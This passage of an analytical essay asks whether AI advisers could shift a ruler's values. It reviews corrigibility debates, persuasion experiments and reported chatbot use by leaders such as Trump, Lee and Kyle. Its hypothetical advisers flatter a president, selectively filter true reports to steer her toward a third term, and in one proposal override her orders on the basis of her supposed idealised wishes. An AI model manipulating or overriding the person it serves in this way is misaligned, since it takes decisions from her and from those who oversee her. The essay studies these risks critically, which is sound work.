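Dai then asked whether the AI should answer to the original user or the current one. If it answers to the original user, nothing pulls it back towards his old values once he has changed his mind. If it answers to the current user, the basin may exist, but the AI can move it. Christiano said it should "definitely" be the current user. He wanted the AI to influence the user's values only in the way the user wants, so that the user would be no worse off than if he had reflected on his own. Dai feared that small misunderstandings about this could add up to a large drift, and that many users have only a vague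 idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own habits would shape the rest.

Christiano's question would work quite well on the adviser in Version C, because that adviser would have to lie about its aim. The adviser in Version B could truthfully answer that it was trying to find reports the president would value. In her first year she might have told it to look for accurate reports instead, but in her sixth she might thank it. Armstrong made a related point about the valet, who could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities.

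The two men agreed that corrigibility leaves these problems open. Christiano suspected that over the last few centuries compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties had changed people's values more than AI would, in ways that people never endorsed. Dai expected that superintelligent AI systems would eventually carry all or most communication between people. The comparison with schooling is less reassuring for a ruler than for a society, because schools shaped a whole population, including people who disagreed with one another, while the president's adviser shapes one person whom everyone else has to obey.

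### Answering to a president who does not exist

One response to Dai was that an AI system could be corrigible by someone other than the actual user, such as an idealised version of the user or a person in a safe environment. Dai had already proposed something similar, in which the idealised people would be detailed computer simulations of human brains, living together in familiar and supportive surroundings where nobody could manipulate them. The AI's final goal would be defined by what they would conclude after reflection. Running such simulations would take far too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people. If those people became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out what the simulated people would conclude.

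An idealised president would have read every report, including the ones the adviser left out, and thought about term limits without anyone flattering her. A critic of Dai's proposal said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. The reply was that the idealised people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought they needed. Dai accepted that even they might not be perfectly safe.

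This is a version of the privileged objective, with the idealised president's views as θ*. Carroll and colleagues trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. They doubt that anyone could put a person into such a state to ask her what she wants. An idealised president's conclusions may also depend on what she reads first, and somebody has to choose her reading.

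The proposal would make the adviser disobey a ruler whenever her stated wishes differed from those she would hold after proper reflection. Suppose the president orders the troops home, and the adviser refuses because, after such reflection, she would have left them at the border. Neither she nor her ministers can consult this hypothetical version of her. If the adviser has calculated correctly, she is obeying her own better judgment. If it has made a mistake, or its maker has tampered with the calculation, she has lost power to a machine acting in her name. When Parliamentarians in the English Civil War claimed to know the king's true interests, people could at least see them and argue with them.

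An AI adviser could follow the wishes the president forms while protected from its influence. This option is less ambitious and easier to check, because she would still be a real person whom ministers could question. She could spend a month each year away from the adviser, get her reports from people who don't use it, and review her standing orders before she returned. However, a month might not be long enough for six years of the adviser's influence to wear off.

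### Changes worth allowing

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems can wrong people by causing illegitimate changes in their values or by preventing legitimate ones. She starts from the claim that human values are malleable, and argues that some changes in them are acceptable, others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect which ones occur. She also made this case in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

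Her second kind of wrong explains what is missing from the cautious objectives. The constrained objective would keep flattery from changing the president, but it would also keep the honest adviser in Version A from changing her mind with good evidence. The initial objective would work against the general's doubts about imprisoning journalists. An adviser following either objective could claim that it had left the ruler's values alone.

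Ammann suggests, as a preliminary criterion, judging whether a change is legitimate by how far the person determined it herself. The general's doubts probably qualify, since they grew out of his friend's arrest and his own reflection. The president's wish in Version C does not, because the adviser controlled the material available for her to reflect on. A reader objected that people sometimes make legal agreements to restrict their future selves, knowing that those selves may disagree, and it is unclear whether that is legitimate. The president's first-month order was such an agreement. She made it freely, and in Version A her later decision to cancel it would also have been free, so the adviser cannot use self-determination alone to decide which to follow.

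*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes giving AI systems and institutions a richer account of what people care about, including how their values might change through growth, reflection and deliberation. For the president, such an account might record that she believed in term limits because she feared that long-serving rulers stop hearing criticism. Her adviser could not learn this from a bare score of 6 or 3. If she later wanted to stay in office, the adviser could ask whether she still had that fear. She might have a good reason not to, such as a new law protecting the press.

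Whoever writes the adviser's objective chooses which version of the ruler it will serve, and a ruler who writes it herself can use only the values she has at the time. A legislature could limit her choice by forbidding any government system to help a ruler exceed her term. The adviser in her sixth year would then have a reason to refuse that did not depend on which version of her was the real one. But legislators and voters also change their minds, and Carroll and colleagues note that their model could apply to the preferences of a whole society. If the same company's AI systems advise the legislators and talk to the voters, the law may change for the same reasons the president's values did.

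## Whether people's values yield to persuasion

AI systems from one company could change the law on term limits only if the president, the legislators and the voters can all be persuaded. Studies of election campaigns and long-running surveys suggest that most adults' existing views are hard to change. Recent experiments with AI suggest that people are easier to persuade, but nearly all of these experiments measured opinions or small actions after a single short conversation.

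### Reasons to expect resistance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to ignore everyone. Communication could therefore have lasted only if listeners had ways to protect themselves. Mercier says people compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and has something to gain, and demand good arguments for conclusions they dislike. For example, a president will be wary when a minister says the country urgently needs a bigger budget for his own ministry, because the minister stands to gain.

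The adviser in Version C would meet less of it, because the president doesn't know that the adviser has anything to gain, and the reports it selects are true. Mercier's argument is most reassuring when a ruler can see what the persuader wants.

Voters can usually see what a campaign wants. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 49 field experiments on real campaigns, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of letters, phone calls and visits on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Rival campaigns could not have hidden an effect by responding, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random and the rivals didn't know who was in which group.

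Campaigns did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. They also changed minds many months before a general election, though the effect faded before election day. One canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report in a summary of their research that, in one state, choosing voters this way gained the organisation 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition.

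Kalla and Broockman argue that contact achieves little when people have a clear cue to follow and hear competing messages. The president is closer to the exceptions because she has no party label to guide her view of her own third term, and in Version C the adviser has removed most of the competing messages from her reading. The adviser can also learn by trial which subjects move her, as the canvassers did with voters.

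### How settled adult values are

Surveys that return to the same people can show whether their views change when no campaign is targeting them. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

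In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed tendency U:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is the person's answer at time t, and vₜ is whatever is influencing her then. If the president is an active updater, a month of alarming news changes her position, and she starts the next month from the new one. If her disposition is settled, she drifts back toward her earlier position.

Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled dispositions, one of their two answers was a passing deviation, and about half of them, or 129, would repeat the newer answer in the third interview.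 The actual number was 147, and the difference suggests that only about 18 people, or 0.8% of the sample, made a lasting change.

On most questions, fewer than 1% of people changed their minds lastingly over two years, and no question showed clear evidence that more than 5% did. At 1% every two years, about 3% of people would change their minds on a given question during the president's six years in office. On some questions, such as general political outlook, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

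Lasting change was more common in habits and commitments that a person's surroundings help to maintain, such as churchgoing, party membership and gun ownership. It was also more common on gay rights, a very prominent issue at the time. Once a president has promoted the officials who agree with her alarming briefings, the people around her will keep her new views in place.

These figures also come from people leading ordinary lives. Someone may keep the same values for decades because she is firmly attached to them, or because nothing ever challenged them for long. The survey can't distinguish the two, and few of the respondents ever faced the kind of daily influence that an adviser could have on a ruler.

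Longer surveys find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels because short ones may miss changes that follow major life events. Lersch found strong evidence that adults' attitudes and values keep changing in lasting ways, although the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports on a large study that found values shift predictably with age. The president's values would probably have changed somewhat in six years whoever had briefed her, but a complete reversal of a firm belief would be unusual.

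### Whether evolution has left room for improvement

A reader of *slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that evolution has already made humans very good at persuasion. If so, the best human persuaders may be close to the limit of how persuasive anything can be, and AI could improve on them only slightly.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, natural selection presumably improved listeners' defences along with speakers' skills, so the best human persuaders may be far from the best possible ones. Second, these defences and skills developed for conversations between humans, who have limited memories and can say only so much in an hour. A speaker without those limits might do better even if its individual sentences were no more persuasive than a good politician's.

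### Conversions

Adults sometimes abandon the values they have lived by. Charles Manson's followers came to commit murder for him. In the other direction, the musician Daryl Davis, who is black, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of them left it.

Neither man relied on argument alone. Manson used drugs and psychological domination, while Davis offered friendship to people who had believed it was impossible. Famous conversions are poor evidence of how easily a typical person changes, because failed attempts are rarely written about, but they show that settled values can give way when someone's whole social life changes. An AI adviser can't drug the president, but it may become her most constant companion and have some say in whom she meets.

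### Persuasion by finding good bargains

A persuader may not have to change anyone's values. When Lyndon Johnson became the Democrats' leader in the United States Senate in the 1950s, the job carried almost no formal authority. Robert Caro recounts in *Master of the Senate* how Johnson learned what each senator wanted, treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, and arranged exchanges that put senators on committees they valued more. Johnson gained a great deal of influence this way, although many senators disliked and distrusted him.

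Johnson brokered bargains rather like a market maker in finance, who stands between buyers and sellers and keeps a small share of what they gain. An AI system that knew the wishes of thousands of officials could find far more of these bargains than Johnson could, and persuade each official by truthfully explaining what he would gain. On this argument, rational persuasion sets a lower limit on how persuasive an AI can be, because the AI could also use lies and emotional pressure. If AI becomes better than any human at finding bargains, it will be superhuman at persuasion even without those methods.

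One objection is that accurate information about people's interests often fails to move them. Governments have spent decades explaining the benefits of exercise, yet many people still don't exercise. A defender of the theory can answer that many people prefer a comfortable evening now to better health in thirty years, so exercising isn't in their interest. That answer is plausible, but it comes close to defining people's interests as whatever they end up doing, and under that definition no failure of persuasion could count against the theory.

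Even if the argument is right, the lower limit applies to what people do, not to what they value. Johnson's senators could trade their votes and keep their convictions. The danger is that each bargain can benefit the people who make it, while together the bargains give the AI so much influence that nobody can safely refuse the next one.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If human persuasion were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, the best human persuaders should at least match AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Preregistered means that they published their plans before collecting data.

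In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI model, and a control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to rely on information.

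| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching was about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. When the researchers estimated each person's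 effect separately, nobody did better than the AI.

The AI also won over 48% of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

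The set-up favoured the AI in some ways. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading. A minister who has known the president for twenty years might be better at persuading her than a world champion debater.

### What speed and length mean for a daily briefing

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues had some of the AI models write messages of roughly human length at human speed. Those models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

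This fits the evolutionary argument quite well, since the AI was no more persuasive than a very good human once it had to write like one. But a real AI adviser wouldn't have to. At full speed, the models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, versus about 12 under the restriction, and the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness across both human and AI groups.

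Human officials are at less of a disadvantage to the AI adviser in writing the president's thirty daily reports than they would be in a live chat, because a ministry can prepare briefings overnight and her reading time limits both sides equally. The adviser's speed matters more once she asks questions. If she doubts that the provinces are as restless as a report suggests, an official may need until the afternoon to answer, while the adviser can immediately give her twenty supporting facts.

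A ruler who questions her AI adviser closely to protect herself may become easier to persuade by doing so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Her staff could check the adviser's claims, but if each took ten minutes, checking the 37 claims from one 14-minute conversation would take more than six hours. Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not recognise false claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An adviser may therefore gain little by lying, and if all 37 claims were true but one-sided, the staff would find no errors.

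Researchers don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might simply make a case look strong. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. If that is the reason, an adviser that has learned over six years which arguments work on the president would need very few claims.

A government could limit the length and speed of its AI adviser's replies. In the experiment, these limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but the president would still spend every morning with an adviser as persuasive as those debaters.

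### How much more persuasive AI could become

The best evidence on whether AI persuasion is still improving comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective models, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

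More information also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, the AI gained 4.2 points by making 37 claims instead of 12, which is about 2.6 points for each doubling. If the pattern continued, the AI would need 74 claims to gain the next 2.6 points and 148 to gain the 2.6 after that. No reader could take in many more doublings, so any ceiling may depend more on people's attention than on the AI's skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which people's openness to persuasion has hard psychological limits.

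Giving the models people's initial opinions or personal details increased their persuasive effect by an average of only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the much larger study in *Science*. These results count against the popular fear that AI will find everyone's personal weaknesses. But a few survey answers reveal far less about a person than six years of daily conversation, and no experiment has given a model that much knowledge of anyone.

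The main practical obstacle to persuading the public is getting their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot unless they were paid. But a ruler reads briefings and asks questions about them as part of her job. A moderately persuasive adviser could therefore influence her more than a highly persuasive one would influence voters who ignored it.

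### How long the effects last

In a second large study from 2025, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The model moved them by 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards its candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In a similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the effect was above 10 points.

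Kalla and Broockman's work would lead us to expect this difference, because voters had a party to follow in the presidential race but not on psychedelics. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. It still shifted their views, and the president in Version C has had no such warning.

Several of the experiments went back to participants later:

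| Subject and persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates, AI | 1 month | About a third |
| British policies, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policies, several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policies, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, which may be chance |
| Donations to charity, AI | About 4.5 months | None detected |

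In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their own experiments. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Some of the effect of a 14-minute chat had lasted for months, but most of it had faded.

This gives some support to the idea that a president should spend a month each year away from her adviser. About 60% of GPT-4o's effect disappeared within a month of a single conversation. Six years of influence might not fade as quickly, because she would have acted on her new views and appointed people who shared them.

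The published results don't show whether the lasting effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose each conversation moves the president by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 last. If every conversation added another 1.9 lasting points, twenty of them would move her permanently by 38 points. But each new conversation might only restore what had faded since the last one. She would then stay about 13 points from her own position while the briefings continued, and return most of the way within a year of their ending.

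For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. An adviser that never leaves can renew its effects every day, so they don't need to last. The president only has to want a third term on the day she declares that she will stay and on the days she signs the necessary orders. After that, she may find it hard to go back even if she no longer wants the term.

### From opinions to values

Most of these experiments measured whether people agreed with a policy or preferred a candidate. People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values, because the new opinion may be only a derived preference. Since the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information, much of the measured effect was probably a change in derived preferences. The experiments are therefore evidence that an adviser could raise the president's estimate of the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%, but much weaker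 evidence that an adviser could make her less averse to outstaying her term.

The 2025 experiments hint that appeals to values are less effective than appeals to facts. Models instructed to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, did significantly worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. But moral reframing works with the values a person already has, so the result doesn't show how well an attempt to replace them would work.

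Experiments on moral views bear more directly on whether values yield to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. But a person might change their stance on one question without changing the standard behind it. For example, a president could decide that one emergency justifies a third term and still believe in term limits for every other president.

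AI can also change what people do without a matching change in their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by more than 10 percentage points. Across different models and methods, the effect on people's attitudes was uncorrelated with the effect on their behaviour. An AI adviser might therefore persuade a president to sign something while her stated views stayed much the same, and a study that recorded only her views would miss the adviser's influence.

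The largest gap in the evidence is on repeated use. Participants in the 2026 policy experiments could take part several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different proposal every time. Google DeepMind's study of covert steering also used brief conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

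A study that filled this gap would follow several thousand people for a year or more as they made real decisions. Some would use an AI assistant that leaned slightly but consistently towards one value, such as loyalty over fairness, while others would use a balanced assistant or none. Researchers would measure participants' values, not only their opinions, before this period, several times during it, and some months after taking the assistants away. With at least three measurements, they could use Kiley and Vaisey's method to separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

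The study would have to be large. Suppose answers on a value scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, though adjusting for people's initial answers would reduce the number.

Nobody appears to have published such a study. Ethics committees might reasonably refuse to let researchers secretly alter people's values for a year, but researchers could avoid that objection by randomly assigning people to commercially available assistants that favour different values. The group without an assistant may be harder to recruit, because each year fewer people will be willing to go without one.

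## What is known about leaders who consult AI systems

The evidence on leaders comes from experiments on politicians with much less power than heads of government and from a few reported conversations between leaders and chatbots. None of these conversations, as reported, shows that a leader's values changed. Heads of government would be hard to recruit for a year-long study of their values.

### Whether rulers are harder to move than the public

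There are good reasons to expect rulers to resist an AI adviser's influence. By the time a president takes office, for example, she has spent perhaps twenty years listening to lobbyists, donors and party rivals who wanted something from her. She has defended many of her views in public, so if she changes one, opponents will quote her old speeches. Her staff read what she signs, and her rivals would gladly expose a foolish decision.

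But holding office weakens several of these protections. The president may have ten minutes for a decision that an ordinary person would think about for a week. Officials who want to keep their jobs bring her good news, and fewer people dare to contradict her as the years pass, so the AI may seem to be her only adviser with nothing to gain.

### Experiments on politicians and officials

Politicians are good at rejecting evidence they dislike. In survey experiments for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information that sometimes conflicted with their existing attitudes, and found that those attitudes biased their interpretations. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it made the politicians rely on their attitudes even more.

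AI models persuade the public mainly by making many claims. If rulers resemble the Danish politicians, this method may work badly on them when they dislike the conclusion, but their resistance would not protect them from a conclusion they welcome. In Version B, the president already enjoyed reports that portrayed her as indispensable, so she had no reason to resist them. She might even use her skill at rejecting evidence to dismiss warnings from officials.

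Politicians act on evidence when they have little reason to reject it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs when they saw them. In another, telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors presumably already wanted the revenue, so the experiment shows that information can change what leaders do without changing their goals.

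Other experiments suggest that politicians are no better than the public at avoiding common errors of judgment. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than other people to persist with a course they had already invested in, and to favour an option presented as the status quo. An AI adviser steering the president towards a third term could use both tendencies by describing it as finishing the school reform she had started.

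Evidence on how people treat advice from machines is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, using an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A president who uses a chatbot daily but has never studied how one works might fall in the middle group. However, the participants were members of the public who were not responsible for a real decision.

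*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants that found no sign that they followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. This may be partly because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had recently made Dutch officials more aware of the risks. A single prediction from an algorithm is also very different from an adviser that can answer objections. None of these experiments gave officials a conversational AI adviser, let alone one they used for months.

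### What Trump asked Grok

The best-known case of a leader consulting AI is Trump's use of Grok, which TIME magazine reported on 1 October 2026. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main passage. During a secret Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. He was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as a repressive ruler with very little public support and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate if he fell. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets.

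The report does not establish that Grok influenced the decision. The account of the conversation comes from an unnamed official, and Trump was already putting Venezuela under heavy pressure. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* mentions a maritime blockade and the designation of Maduro's government as a terrorist organisation, as well as the missile strikes. To judge Grok's influence, we would have to know what Trump would have done if Grok had predicted riots.

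Some retellings went further than TIME's original report. TechCrunch wrote in a headline that Grok had reportedly encouraged Trump to carry out the capture. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a news agency report, pointed out that TIME's information did not indicate that Grok had directly recommended it.

Even if Grok's answer tipped the decision, it would have done so by changing what Trump expected to happen, and his reasons for wanting the operation could have stayed the same. Questions about a president's legacy are closer to his values because they concern how he wants to be remembered, but the published accounts concentrate on Venezuela.

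The case is better evidence about how trust in an adviser grows. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". However, a correct prediction is poor evidence of an adviser's honesty when it is also the answer the leader hoped for. Suppose a ruler thinks it equally likely that his adviser is accurate or merely flattering. When celebrations are going to follow an operation, an accurate adviser predicts them 90% of the time, and a flattering one always does. After a correct prediction of celebrations, the chance that the adviser is the accurate one is

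0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The ruler should therefore trust the adviser slightly less than before. If it had predicted riots and riots had followed, he could have ruled out that it was a flatterer.

TIME's reporting also suggests that a leader can resist pollsters while being open to influence from a chatbot and its owner. In the account by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, Trump saw but ignored polls showing that Americans feared AI would take their jobs, raise their bills and escape human control, and TIME's sources described him as hard to persuade. But in its passage about Grok, TIME described him as increasingly in thrall to the technology executives courting him.

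24 Kanal also claims that the conversation with Grok inspired Trump to give American AI companies a free hand. That is doubtful, because he had already revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, eleven months before the meeting.

### Advice that arrives through the staff

Leaders who don't use chatbots can still receive chatbot advice through their officials. In a letter to Trump published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), two members of Congress cite a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that the intelligence report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

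People corrected this false belief in time, and it changed no one's goals. But the case shows that a chatbot's mistake can reach the people planning a military operation in what looks like an ordinary intelligence report. A president who distrusted AI might give such a report more weight than she would give the chatbot.

Grok is spreading through the American government. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management all use it to some extent. According to Antena 3, the Pentagon's AI chief said in June that the military had used Grok in the war against Iran to help deploy forces and select targets. A president who asked a department to check Grok's answer might therefore get a reply that also came from Grok.

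### Lee's Gemini check and Kyle's ChatGPT questions

Critics said that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, could undermine the independence of two investigative bodies by inviting their officials to a cabinet meeting. Lee replied on social media that he had checked the matter with Google's Gemini. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* describes the outcry that followed. Before taking office, Lee had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis.

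Lee was already under attack for his position when he cited Gemini to defend it, so the episode doesn't show that Gemini gave him the position or changed his mind. It looks more like the motivated reasoning in the Danish experiments, with a chatbot supplying the support. A leader who asks whether his critics are wrong also reveals which answer he would like, and AI models tend to agree with users who state their opinions. The public reaction suggests that leaders can lose support by citing an AI's endorsement, which gives other leaders a reason not to disclose their own use of AI.

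New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and reported on them in *Revealed: How the UK tech secretary uses ChatGPT for policy advice* (2025). Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. His department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

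Kyle could have put most of his questions to a search engine or a junior aide. The question about businesses could have affected policy, because an answer that stressed regulation over cost, for example, might have suggested a different remedy. The records do not show whether he acted on the answer. As a minister, Kyle was not a ruler in this sense, since he answered to a prime minister and a cabinet. But his case is better documented than Trump's, because the public has the text of his exchanges rather than a witness's memory of them.

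### The demand for the White House records

In a letter of 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked Trump to preserve every prompt and answer from his and his staff's official use of chatbots. They relied on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which gives the United States ownership of documents that a president and his staff create or receive for official duties. Raskin and Garcia argue that chatbot conversations plainly qualify, although no court has ruled on this.

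House Democrats also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to IBTimes UK, the briefing was to cover ten areas, including Trump's use of chatbots and any use in the presence of outsiders such as Musk. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* adds that they wanted to know whether suppliers could train their models on what White House staff typed. The answer would help establish whether a president's conversations could shape the systems that later advise him.

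Part of the letter concerns something close to Version D. Raskin and Garcia warn that chatbots can serve their designers' agendas, and cite the July 2025 episode in which Grok praised Hitler after Musk had it altered to give less "politically correct" answers. The episode shows that an owner can change a chatbot's political answers, but the result was blatant and widely noticed. It is not evidence that anyone slanted Grok's answers to Trump.

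A White House official responded that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, but the Justice Department issued an opinion on 1 April 2026 that the main law, the Presidential Records Act, is unconstitutional. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* calls this conclusion surprising, since presidents had traditionally complied without serious objection. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports that the administration argued in court that keeping the records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. The second argument is weaker for chatbots, which have no careers to protect, though a president might ask them fewer frank questions if he expected historians to read the conversations.

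Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep following the Act. American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, says his order covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the US DOGE Service and all the president's advisers. The president is not on that list, so the order may not cover questions he typed into an AI system himself. An appeals court heard the case on 16 October, and its judges pressed the administration's lawyer on the limits of a president's authority over his papers.

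There seems to be no public account of a briefing after the letter. Raskin and Garcia were in the House minority and could not compel one. On 11 November, the day of their deadline, the White House warned that Democrats' planned investigations in general might amount to "blatant criminality", according to WHDH's *White House warns Dems planned Trump investigations could cross into criminal conduct*. Garcia replied that Trump was clearly hiding something.

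By then, Democrats had won control of the House in the midterm elections. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The investigations Hendrix and Jackson list for the last week of November concern companies such as Nvidia and Google, not the chatbot records. If the new committees pursue those records, they may also have to look outside the White House, because the December conversation could have taken place on Musk's own account and his company might hold the only copy.

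## Detecting a change in a ruler's values caused by an adviser

Even if investigators obtained every conversation between a president and her AI adviser, they would still have to show that her values changed, that the adviser caused the change, and that its influence was illegitimate. Showing a change requires a reliable comparison between the president and her earlier self. To show that the adviser caused it, investigators must also work out what she would have wanted without the adviser, which nobody observed. Showing that the influence was illegitimate also requires a standard for judging influence, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the standard.

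### Comparing the president with her earlier self

The easiest method is to record a ruler's views early. Before taking office, a president could write down her position on term limits, her reasons for it and what would change her mind, and leave the document with a court. Six years later, a panel could ask her the same questions. Without the document, she would have to rely on memory, and she might sincerely misremember having always had doubts. Her reasons are more useful than her position because a change in position alone would not show whether her beliefs or her values had changed.

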